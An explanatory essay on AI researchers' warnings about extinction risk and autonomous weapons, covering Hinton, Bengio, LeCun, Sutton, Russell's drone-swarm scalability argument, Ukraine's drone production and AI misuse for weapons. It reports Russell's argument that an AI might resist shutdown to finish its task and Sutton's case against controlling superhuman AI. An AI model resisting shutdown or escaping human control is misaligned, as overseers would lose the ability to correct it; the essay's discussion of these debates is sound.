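Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. According to Neuron Makers' *The Warning*, an online history of the field, he telephoned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in late April. He was therefore still an employee when the pause letter appeared in March, which may be one reason he is not among its prominent signers. By the end of May he had resigned,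 and his name is first on the extinction statement.

Hinton argues by comparing digital computers with brains. People can share what they have learned only slowly, by talking, reading or demonstrating. Two copies of a neural network can train on different data and then exchange the changes in their parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned, so that each copy benefits from the other's training. Pursuit's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, an article from the University of Melbourne, quotes Hinton's comparison with 10,000 people where "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it".

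Bengio heard Hinton make this case in a talk in Cambridge in May 2023 and added that speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second. At that rate, sending the billion 16-bit parameters of a fairly small network would take 13 years. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, ordinary in a data centre, would take less than two seconds. Computers also calculate exactly and can make perfect copies of what they have learned.

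This is a good argument that AI would not stop at the human level. If a machine could learn as well as a person from the same experience, thousands of connected copies would soon know more than any person. The argument doesn't establish when such a machine will exist or what it would do with its knowledge. A system could be far more capable than people and still do what they ask. Hinton and Bengio's case for a risk of extinction therefore also depends on the claim that people cannot yet ensure control of such a system.

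Both men later supported a stronger demand than the pause. In 2025 they signed a Future of Life Institute (FLI) statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported this when the statement had just over 2,000 signatures, and FLI has since counted 134,015. Unlike the pause, the ban has no fixed end date. It also goes further than what Bengio asked for in 2023, when he wanted people to accept "a certain slowdown" in technological progress for the sake of safety.

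### Which weapons signers joined the later appeals

Other well-known researchers also signed letters about weapons, and they are a useful comparison for Bengio and Hinton. The two wrote the Canadian letter with Ian Kerr, Richard Sutton and Doina Precup. *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the news site Portside's copy of that year's weapons letter, lists LeCun, Oren Etzioni, Peter Norvig and Demis Hassabis among the signers. At the time, Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and Norvig was a research director at Google. Toby Walsh, who did more than anyone else to organise the letters, also belongs in the comparison.

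| Researcher | Appeal about weapons | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Canadian letter, 2017, and others | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2015 weapons letter; Canadian letter, 2017 | Not among prominent signers | Signed |
| Peter Norvig | 2015 weapons letter | Not among prominent signers | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | 2015 weapons letter; 2018 pledge | Not among prominent signers | Signed |
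| Yann LeCun | 2015 weapons letter | Not among prominent signers | Did not sign |
| Oren Etzioni | 2015 weapons letter | Not among prominent signers | Not listed |
| Richard Sutton | Canadian letter, 2017 | Not among prominent signers | Not listed |
| Doina Precup | Canadian letter, 2017 | Not among prominent signers | Not listed |
| Toby Walsh | Organised the 2015 and 2017 letters | Not among prominent signers | Not listed |
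| Ian Kerr | Canadian letter, 2017 | Died in 2019 | Died in 2019 |

The column on the pause letter is less reliable than the other because it relies on a selection of about 110 prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute published in May 2023. The institute had good reason to include a Turing Award winner or the chief executive of Google DeepMind, so their absence suggests that they did not sign. Someone less famous could have signed without being listed.

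The Center for AI Safety has published the names of several hundred people who signed the extinction statement, but its web page displays them in batches, which makes it harder to confirm that someone did not sign. LeCun's absence is clear, because DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted at the time that he was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had not signed. The lists do not explain why Etzioni and Precup appear to be missing. They may have disagreed with the statement or not answered an email asking them to sign.

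Of the nine people in the table who were alive in 2023, four signed the extinction statement. The split is similar among the twelve AI researchers whom Portside named as signers in 2015. Five of them signed the later statement (Russell, Hinton, Hassabis, Norvig and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft), six did not (LeCun, Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Martha Pollack and Henry Kautz), and Nils Nilsson died in 2019. These are small groups of famous people, so the proportions are weak evidence about the other 3,000 researchers.

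The roboticist Ronald Arkin signed the extinction statement after arguing for years that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Torsten Reil also signed it, as co-chief executive of Helsing, a German company that develops AI for armed forces. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is among the prominent signers of the pause letter but is not on the Center for AI Safety's list of people who signed the extinction statement.

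A researcher could oppose autonomous weapons without fearing extinction from AI, or the reverse. The two views might still occur together more often than by chance. Checking this would require knowing how many researchers who refused to sign the weapons letter later signed the extinction statement, but nobody kept a list of refusals.

### LeCun's reasons for rejecting the warnings

Among those who declined, LeCun is the most useful comparison because his career is so similar to Bengio's and Hinton's. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same work on deep learning, and by 2023 LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta. He called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). He was still criticising such warnings in October 2025, when The Decoder's *The AI pause group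 is back with another warning about superintelligence* cited his objections to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

LeCun has often defended this view in public, with two main arguments. He holds that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also holds that the wish to dominate others evolved in social animals and does not come from intelligence, so engineers would have to build it into a machine deliberately.

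Bengio had accepted the first argument before 2023, and his disagreement with LeCun about it is partly about what will happen in the future. The second argument does not fully answer Russell, who had argued that a system may resist being switched off just to finish its task, even if it does not want power for its own sake. LeCun would have to show that engineers can reliably prevent this. He thinks they can, much as they learned to make aircraft safe, but Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how.

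Bengio gave evidence that the disagreement was not only about when AI would reach human levels of broad competence. In his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*), he said that recent advances had led many leading researchers, "including us three" (Hinton, LeCun and himself), to revise their estimates of when this would happen. If this is accurate, LeCun also brought his date forward but still did not become alarmed. However, this is Bengio's description of a colleague who disagreed with him, and LeCun may have shortened his estimate by much less than the other two.

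LeCun's job at Meta may also explain his position, since the Center for AI Safety pointed out that no leaders from Meta signed. But Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, did sign, as did the heads of three companies with as much to lose from regulation.

### Sutton's case for giving AI freedom

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He thinks people should not try to control superhuman AI. Unlike LeCun's position, his doesn't depend on such AI being far off or easy to control.

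Sutton set out this view at a University of Toronto conference in 2023, which Rifat summarised in *What is the future of AI alignment?* He argued that people with different goals mostly live together peacefully, so AI systems with their own goals could too. He thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to choose them. He also thought that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people should not resist the rise of machines that may become their "successors". In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he described AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and opposed centralised control based on fear.

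The comparison with human society is the weakest part of the argument. People with different goals cooperate partly because they need one another and because no individual is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Courts and police deal with many of those who try. A system much more capable than people might need nothing from them and have little to fear from their institutions. People hunted the great auk to extinction in the nineteenth century and have wiped out other species too. These extinctions contradict Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who said at the same event that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones.

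Sutton also drew a different lesson from chatbots than Bengio did. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that large language models mimic people rather than work out what to do. He expects future AI to become much more powerful by learning from its own experience. So ChatGPT was weaker evidence to him than to Bengio that human-level AI was near, although he has no doubt that more powerful AI will come.

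In 2017 Sutton supported a weapons ban by signing a letter that demanded meaningful human control, and six years later he argued against insisting on control of AI. These positions may be compatible. Rifat reports that Sutton would not give every system unrestricted autonomy, and that self-driving cars were among his exceptions. An armed drone could be another, because it is a tool that somebody sends to kill, and the objection to it does not depend on how people should treat a machine with goals of its own. Commenting on the Canadian letter, Sutton said that AI is neither good nor bad in itself, and "It is up to us to see that it is used wisely."

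### Walsh's continued work on weapons

Walsh supports stronger AI regulation. In a 2026 speech at Australia's National Press Club, he accused the government of "not regulating the harms of AI adequately" and of letting large technology firms dominate the political debate, according to Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*. Walsh, who had served on a temporary group of 12 experts advising the government on AI, also criticised ministers for dropping plans for a dedicated AI law.

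He has also kept working on military AI. Inside UNSW's *AI Insider* (2025), an interview published by his university, took place just after he returned from the NATO summit in The Hague, where he had met the other members of an international commission on responsible military uses of AI. He still called AI the third revolution in warfare, the phrase he and the other signers had used ten years earlier.

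He has also discussed machines that outsmart people, for instance with the novelist Jeanette Winterson at the Sydney Writers' Festival in 2025, so his absence from the extinction statement doesn't mean he ignores the subject, and it isn't a recorded refusal to sign. He was the main organiser of the weapons letters and kept asking for rules on weapons and on the harms AI already causes, but he took no visible part in either of the 2023 appeals.

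### What may have separated the signers

Researchers could sign the 2015 weapons letter without agreeing about advanced AI. Its signers said that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", using existing techniques. Someone who expected human-level AI in ten years and someone who expected it in three hundred could both accept this.

Differing expectations about how soon AI would arrive and how capable it would be are more likely to have divided the signers than views on weapons. To sign the extinction statement, a researcher had to think that AI might become capable enough to endanger humanity, and soon enough to deserve attention now. Bengio's account fits this explanation well, since he knew Russell's argument for years and acted on it only when his estimate changed. Hinton's argument about copies that share what they learn concerns capability.

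Sutton expects AI to surpass people and welcomes it, so he differs from Hinton mainly about values. LeCun and Bengio disagree about how hard AI will be to control, as well as about current technology. Bengio's appeal to Szilard also raises a disagreement about the burden of proof. Two researchers could both put the chance of catastrophe at a few percent, yet one might call for precautions while the other waited for better evidence.

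The appeals also asked for different things. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) remarked on how short the extinction statement is. It doesn't commit signers to any particular measure, which may be why Hassabis, whose company the pause would have affected, could sign it.

Bengio suspected that motives as well as evidence shaped researchers' views of AI risk. The 2015 signers had written that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons, so they would give up little under a ban, and it would protect their field's reputation. Bengio wrote that it was harder to accept that advanced AI might be catastrophic, because researchers had to question the value of their own work. He thought he had avoided facing the risk for years. He asked people on both sides, including himself, to examine their biases.

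## Autonomous weapons and advanced AI as weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons is that they would let a few people kill a very large number of others. A soldier can fire only one rifle at a time, so an army that wants to kill more people needs more soldiers. If each weapon can find its own victims, the army needs only more weapons. Russell has argued this since his 2015 talk in Geneva, and some people who fear the misuse of advanced AI now make much the same argument.

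### Why deaths could rise with the number of weapons

The argument has four steps:

1. An autonomous weapon needs no human supervisor after launch.
2. Because it has no crew or pilot, it can be small and cheap.
3. The number of deaths therefore depends on how many weapons an attacker has, and no longer on how many people take part.
4. So a few people with enough weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb.

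In January 2016 Russell compared autonomous weapons with Kalashnikov rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only in the hands of a million soldiers, who need practically a whole state to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need just a few people to acquire and program them. Russell calls such weapons "scalable", a computing term for a service that can do a thousand times as much with a thousand times the hardware. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that once a machine decides whom to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He gave the example of Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one.

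Armies have practical reasons to stop supervising each weapon. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, Kallenborn (2020) argued that nobody could provide an operator for every attack drone in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands, and that even operators who only approved attacks would struggle to follow the video from so many moving cameras. But he also saw reasons for armies to hold back, since a swarm that went wrong could kill their own soldiers or wander into a neutral country. He concluded only that fully autonomous swarms were plausible.

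Small size and low cost matter as much as autonomy. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, Russell said he was not very worried about swarms of robot tanks. A new American M1A2 tank costs about $9 million, and there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city. He sees autonomous tanks mainly as weapons for wars between major powers.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020) that a weapon of mass destruction is one that lets a single person directly kill many people "with very little additional support structure", such as an army. With guns, aircraft and tanks, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of attackers. The definition does not require radiation, poison or disease, so a swarm of autonomous weapons with ordinary explosives can meet it.

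However, the definition applies only to using a weapon, not to making one. Developing and building a nuclear bomb takes thousands of people, and making a million drones takes factories. Much of the dispute about swarms is therefore about who could make or buy one.

### What Aguirre's example would cost

Aguirre supposed that a manufacturer could eventually make small lethal drones for $100 each. He doubled this to $200 to allow for delivery. If half the drones fail, an attacker needs two for each death, which costs $400. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

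He compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people and injure 400,000. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. At $100 million per warhead, each death would cost $500, close to the figure for the drones. But the drones would be far cheaper to develop, and a buyer could start with a few.

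Aguirre offered the $100 price as plausible for near-future technology, not as the price of an existing weapon. The estimated cost per death is also very sensitive to his assumptions, because it is the price of a drone divided by its success rate. If a drone costs five times as much and succeeds half as often, each death costs ten times as much.

He also expected leaders to be more willing to use a swarm than a nuclear bomb. A swarm would leave buildings standing and the territory habitable, and an attacker could aim it at one ethnic group, which might ease the attacker's conscience. Aguirre conceded that a more responsible army could use the same ability to spare civilians.

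Nuclear war also has a clear threshold, because everyone knows when the first bomb has gone off. In his 2022 essay Russell warned that a conflict between swarms could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any such line. Kallenborn thought the same lack of a threshold could help a government control escalation, since it could send a handful of drones as a signal. The two views are compatible, because a government that can choose the size of its attack has more control over its own actions, but its enemy is less able to tell where the attacks will stop.

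### Why Russell appealed to national self-interest

Russell preferred this argument to the one about accidental killing because it gets stronger as software improves, while the other gets weaker. Better software helps a weapon find every member of a group that someone wants dead.

Moral objections had some support even among soldiers and arms manufacturers. Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. In 2016, the chairman of the arms company BAE Systems called the idea "fundamentally wrong". But Russell did not expect such objections to sway governments.

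Russell's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. In 1966 a group of biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass killing that many countries could have. President Richard Nixon came to believe that they would make the United States less safe, and renounced them in 1969. Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell hoped both governments would see that they had already accepted his argument in the case of biological weapons.

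Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent than they look, because they were never very useful on a battlefield. Kallenborn made this point in a conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). Armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because the wind could carry them back to their own side. Drones don't have this drawback, and a government that renounced autonomous ones would give up weapons its generals want.

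### The film *Slaughterbots*

Russell decided to make *Slaughterbots* after meeting a senior official at the US Defense Department, who assured him that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell concluded that if this official had misunderstood the campaign, everyone else probably had too. He wrote a one-page outline, but by his own account little of it survived, and the production company came up with the sales presentation that opens the film.

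The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional arms company demonstrates on stage a tiny drone that recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and kills a mannequin. He then promotes the drones for much larger attacks. A second storyline follows the killings of politicians and students by unknown attackers. The drone is computer-generated, even when it sits in the actor's hand.

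Russell recalled that a CNN website article called the film "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". He was pleased that journalists gradually began illustrating the subject with stills from the film instead of pictures of the Terminator.

The arms dealer claims that nothing can stop his drones. When Crowder asked whether this was true, Russell answered that a salesman would of course say so, but that he himself knew of no effective defence against a very large swarm, although the Defense Department had been looking for one for over ten years.

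### Scharre's objections and the replies

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the working group behind the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. By 2017 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and in December he published a critique of the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In the opening, which CNAS (2017) reproduced, he called it "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. His doubts were about four things that the story takes for granted, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

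- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments will be unable to keep military drones away from terrorists.
- Terrorists will be able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged "from questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He also doubted that a ban would help, because terrorists already had access to the underlying technology.

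Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn of FLI replied point by point in 2018. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a paper on autonomous weapons as a global risk, summarises their argument that states may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack. Their first point is stronger than it may seem, because a government could buy drones to fight another army, and a later government or a thief could then use them on civilians.

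Scharre answered in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that both sides agreed about what was technically possible and disagreed about how people and institutions would respond. Armed groups had just used 13 home-made drones to attack a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats to attack a tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre expected larger and more autonomous attacks, eventually with swarms. But he thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

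Scharre had a good case that the film was too pessimistic about defences. Three years earlier, *Counter-Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) had set out ways to defeat robotic swarms, while urging the US military to build its own. Scharre told Breaking Defense that people could stop drones with jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones or bullets, and that a growing threat would give them more reason to invest in countermeasures. Russell accepted that one swarm might fight another, but pointed out that because the attacker chooses the place, the defender would need drones waiting almost everywhere an attack might come. His objection matters most for cities, because a government cannot concentrate defences around every street as an army can around a base.

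Russell argued that the ban should stop mass production rather than the spread of knowledge. People can just as well pilot a few dozen drones by hand, so autonomy adds little until there are tens of thousands. Recipes for chemical weapons are also easy to find, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept large quantities off the market. He thought inspectors could look for secret factories in a similar way.

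Several years later, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell wrote that he saw no obvious way to stop people from making a few autonomous weapons at home, which he expected to raise the death toll of an atrocity from tens to hundreds. He thought large swarms might cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions. To prevent such swarm attacks, he wanted drone manufacturers to check who their customers are and build in switches that disable the drones, and he wanted a treaty to stop arms companies from selling finished autonomous weapons.

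This answers Scharre's claim that a ban would be useless, provided that governments can tell a factory for autonomous weapons from any other drone factory. They may find this hard, because an army could buy piloted drones legally and change the software later. To prevent this, Russell proposed designing piloted weapons so that new software could not make them autonomous. Inspectors would then have to check the design of each drone model as well as count the drones.

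### Range, shelter and industrial scale

Kyle Bogosian, who posted as kbog on a forum for effective altruists, argued in comments below Aguirre's article that a $100 drone cannot do what the cost example requires. The cheapest models have a range of about 100 metres, so a swarm of them launched from one place could reach only part of a city. Consumer drones that fly for several kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars.

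He also thought people would be hard to reach. At any moment most are in buildings or vehicles, and the drones would run out of power within minutes. Once the alarm spread, everyone else could take shelter, as civilians do during a bombardment. Later drones would then find fewer people outdoors, so deaths would rise more slowly than the number of drones. This is a serious objection to the assumption that half the drones would succeed.

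Bogosian's final objection was that building hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines would be a major industrial project, which he thought no terrorist group could manage. He also found it unrealistic that an army would build them for mass murder and then lose them. He added that three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were harder to make, or less useful, than FLI had claimed. Russell himself wondered in 2021 why the publicly known technology was not more advanced.

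Aguirre replied that Bogosian was speculating about whether attacks or defences would improve faster, and was assuming that governments would protect every possible target. Even if they did, he said, it would cost a lot of money and people would live in fear. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should imagine better defences too. Neither had evidence about a real attack on a city, so they could not settle the question.

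They disagreed less about who would carry out such attacks. Aguirre agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, small states that make or buy the weapons were a far greater risk than terrorists acting alone. He still expected armed groups to get some of the weapons, because companies export drones to many conflicts and such groups have obtained other weapons from states. As an example of a group failing without such help, Kallenborn cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had perhaps a billion dollars and tried to make one of the deadliest known toxins, but a member who fell into a vat of the product was unharmed. Russell replied that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already advertise drones that can attack autonomously.

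### Which swarms count as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn's study examined whether the label fits. The question is difficult because the label has no settled meaning, and one researcher found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some officials use it only for nuclear, biological, chemical and sometimes radiological weapons, which excludes any new kind. Others apply it to anything that kills enough people, which would include the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001.

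Kallenborn instead compared drone swarms with the features that make people treat weapons of mass destruction as special, including how much harm they do, whether they kill indiscriminately, and how they kill. A big enough swarm can pass any threshold for harm. A swarm need not kill indiscriminately if its operators choose the targets, but a fully autonomous one would, since software could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. Swarms kill by ordinary means, with bullets and explosives. He concluded that only armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction.

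Kallenborn and Aguirre reached similar conclusions for nearly opposite reasons. Kallenborn counted autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they cannot distinguish between people well enough, though he allowed that future technology might change this. Aguirre worries more as swarms get better at telling people apart, because an attacker could then target an ethnic group. A perfectly accurate swarm might therefore still count as a weapon of mass destruction by Aguirre's reasoning but not by Kallenborn's.

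The label has legal consequences, because treaties forbid states from placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the seabed. Kallenborn thought these treaties would apply to autonomous swarms. He also suggested extending a UN resolution, which requires states to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from private groups, to cover swarms.

He did not think swarms could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent, because a threat of retaliation has to be believable and an enemy could hope to stop a swarm with the many defences already on sale. One research centre had counted 537 counter-drone systems. Civilians, however, would have little or no protection.

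In his 2021 conversation with Russell, Kallenborn estimated that a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima or Nagasaki, but not as much as the largest hydrogen bombs. Russell agreed about the physical destruction, but thought an attacker could still use a swarm to control a city the size of New York by killing a small, selected part of its population and threatening the rest.

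### Drone warfare up to 2026

The war in Ukraine has confirmed that states can mass-produce cheap armed drones. Ukraine had about 10 drone manufacturers before the war and now has several hundred. It made an estimated 4.5 million drones in 2025 and aimed for seven million in 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed wires* (2026). *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that commanders attribute as many as 70 to 80 percent of casualties to drones. In 2020, Bogosian considered an order for hundreds of thousands of drones a major industrial undertaking. Ukraine now makes about that many in a month, but it has hundreds of companies and a government at war, so his doubts about terrorists still stand.

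Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, restated the mass destruction argument with figures from this war. Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, argued that killing civilians at random requires less autonomy than finding defended targets on a battlefield. Choussat gives a price of about $500 for an armed drone and says that 75 percent of drones never reach their targets. With these numbers, Aguirre's example changes considerably:

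| | Aguirre's example, 2020 | With Choussat's figures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one drone | $100 | $500 |
| Price doubled for delivery | $200 | $1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| Cost of one death | $400 | $4,000 |
| Drones for 100,000 deaths | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost of 100,000 deaths | $40 million | $400 million |

Drones would cost $4,000 a death, about eight times as much as the $100 million warhead, though they don't require a nuclear programme. The new figures are rough. Soldiers with jammers and nets stop more drones than a city would, so 25 percent may be too low for an attack on civilians. But a drone that reaches its target does not always kill, and people indoors are harder to hit.

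The failure rate supports Scharre on one point, since defences stop most drones, but also Russell, since the minority that get through have done great damage. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes how each new drone leads to a countermeasure and then another drone. NDU Press (2024), the US National Defense University's publisher, warned that defence would become harder still as armies develop swarms on a massive scale.

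There is less evidence for weapons without supervisors. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) reported that drones in Ukraine could target people autonomously but that a human still directed them to do so. In 2026 Choussat still listed human guidance among the main weaknesses of existing drones. So, for the most part, an army that wants to fly more drones at once still needs more pilots, and the number of deaths still depends on how many people operate the drones. Both sides have a reason to reduce this dependence on pilots, because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone.

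There are possible exceptions. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Undark summarises reporting that the Israeli army used a data system, Lavender, to choose human targets in Gaza with little oversight. Lavender is not a weapon under the campaigners' definition, but it shows that software can multiply the number of targets even when people carry out the attacks.

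States have also shown that they can hide drones close to a distant target. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed 10 percent of Russia's bombers in this way, and Israel attacked military and nuclear sites from inside Iran, according to Briefly's *The US Must Stop Underestimating Drone Warfare*. Neither operation targeted crowds of people.

*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) records at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in Ukraine from all weapons in October 2026, 95 percent more than a year earlier. *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes 562 of September's civilian casualties, or 23 percent, to short-range drones and 53 percent to long-range missiles and drones.

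All weapons together have killed almost 18,000 civilians since February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). Drones have become a large and growing danger to civilians, but the deaths have accumulated over more than four and a half years. Nothing in these reports resembles Aguirre's example of a single attack that kills 100,000 people. Choussat, too, describes drones as weapons of mass destruction that states are likely to create but that nobody has used.

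Russell's expectation that autonomous weapons would help terrorists and weak states at the expense of strong ones is also uncertain. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine resist a larger enemy. But *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* argues that drones running on large language models could return military power to the two superpowers. If so, the best autonomous weapons would strengthen the American and Chinese governments, which Russell most needs to persuade, and his appeal to their self-interest would be much weaker.

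### From swarms to the misuse of advanced AI

The argument about misuse of advanced AI has almost the same structure. A person who wanted to develop a terrible weapon used to need a team of experts. If AI can do the experts' work, that person can run cheap copies of it instead of recruiting people. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI can help design cheap, highly lethal weapons and that the price of such AI will keep falling. It concludes that the spread of powerful AI will soon put mass destruction within many people's reach unless governments act first.

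In 2021 Russell called it "completely naive" to expect that only well-trained Western armies would have swarm weapons once factories were making millions of them. In November 2026 he gave a similar warning about open-weight models, which can be copied without a factory. This makes the problem harder, because his best answer to Scharre, that inspectors could find mass production, doesn't apply to copying a model. In both cases he has proposed controlling hardware. In 2022 he thought nobody could stop drone software from spreading and wanted to control the physical drones, and for AI he has proposed security locks on chips.

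Campaigners also carried the nuclear comparison from one campaign to the other, but its meaning changed. In August 2015, a week after the weapons letter came out, the Scientific American essay *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* compared the letter to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 appeal against nuclear weapons. Aguirre later compared dollars and deaths, so a critic could check his arithmetic. The 2023 extinction statement mentions nuclear war only to indicate how much priority the risk from AI deserves. It doesn't give a number of deaths or explain how they would happen.

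### Where the comparison breaks down

An autonomous weapon is built to attack, whereas companies sell advanced AI for writing, programming and research. The drone in *Slaughterbots* has no peaceful use that a ban would prevent. An AI model with enough biological knowledge to help a murderer may also help someone develop a vaccine, so removing that knowledge could prevent useful research too.

Advanced AI also fails Aguirre's definition as written, because it does not kill "directly". A drone's software finds a person and the drone attacks. A language model can explain, plan and write code, but someone still has to produce and release a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows how hard this can be even for a rich and determined group. The worry is that an AI adviser might provide the competence the cult lacked. A cyberattack is closer to the drone, because software can carry it out, but to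 kill many people it would have to disable something they need to stay alive.

In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Bajema and Zarka (2026) examined how AI might affect the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They note that these weapons have relied heavily on human expertise, which is where AI could make the most difference. The report is a guide for diplomats to dangers that may emerge over the next five to ten years. Russell's warning about open-weight models is more urgent because it concerns the coming year. Both are forecasts. Forecasts about drones can be checked against production figures and casualty counts, but an assessment of AI and biological weapons has to rely much more on what experts expect.

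Extinction is also a much larger claim than mass killing, and drone production figures do not support it. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing the world's more than eight billion people would take over 16 billion drones. At the seven million a year that Ukraine planned for 2026, building that many would take more than 2,000 years, and more would be needed if people hid or fought back. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* uses a speculative 2006 nanotechnology proposal, involving 50 billion microscopic machines, to discuss extinction by autonomous weapons.

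A pathogen is different because it spreads from person to person, so the number of deaths does not depend on how much the attacker makes. This makes misuse of advanced AI a more plausible route to a worldwide catastrophe than a drone swarm, although a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would still leave most people alive. Many who signed the extinction statement also feared AI systems that cause harm without any human attacker. Aguirre did not expect swarms to cause a global catastrophe directly. In the comments below his article, he wrote that unless autonomous weapons could reproduce themselves, their main danger in the medium term was that they would start a nuclear war.

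## The arms race argument in 2015 and in 2023

The researchers who signed the 2015 weapons letter feared an arms race as much as the weapons themselves. In an arms race, each side builds because it fears the other will, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the same idea in the pause letter, applying it to companies building machines that people might not be able to control.

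### What the two letters say about a race

In the weapons letter on the Future of Life Institute's website, the signers mentioned two familiar arguments, that robots spare the soldiers of the army that owns them and that robots make it easier to start a war. They set both aside and wrote that the "key question" was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting".

They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race was "virtually inevitable" and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive raw materials, so every significant military power would mass-produce them. Some would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

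Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter described an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

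Both letters address the same problem. A government or company that stops alone may only fall behind, so even those that would rather stop will continue unless everyone stops together. The 2015 signers therefore asked for a ban, and in 2023 FLI asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors".

However, the competitors had changed from states to companies. A government can order the companies in its own country to stop, and FLI wanted governments to do this if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. Nobody has similar power over the United States or Russia, which is why the weapons campaigners needed a treaty. AI companies also compete across borders, though, which makes the difference smaller. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that neither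 is meaningfully regulated.

In 2015 the signers believed the arms race had not begun, and a ban would mostly have required governments to give up plans. By 2023 the laboratories were already competing, so a pause would have interrupted their work.

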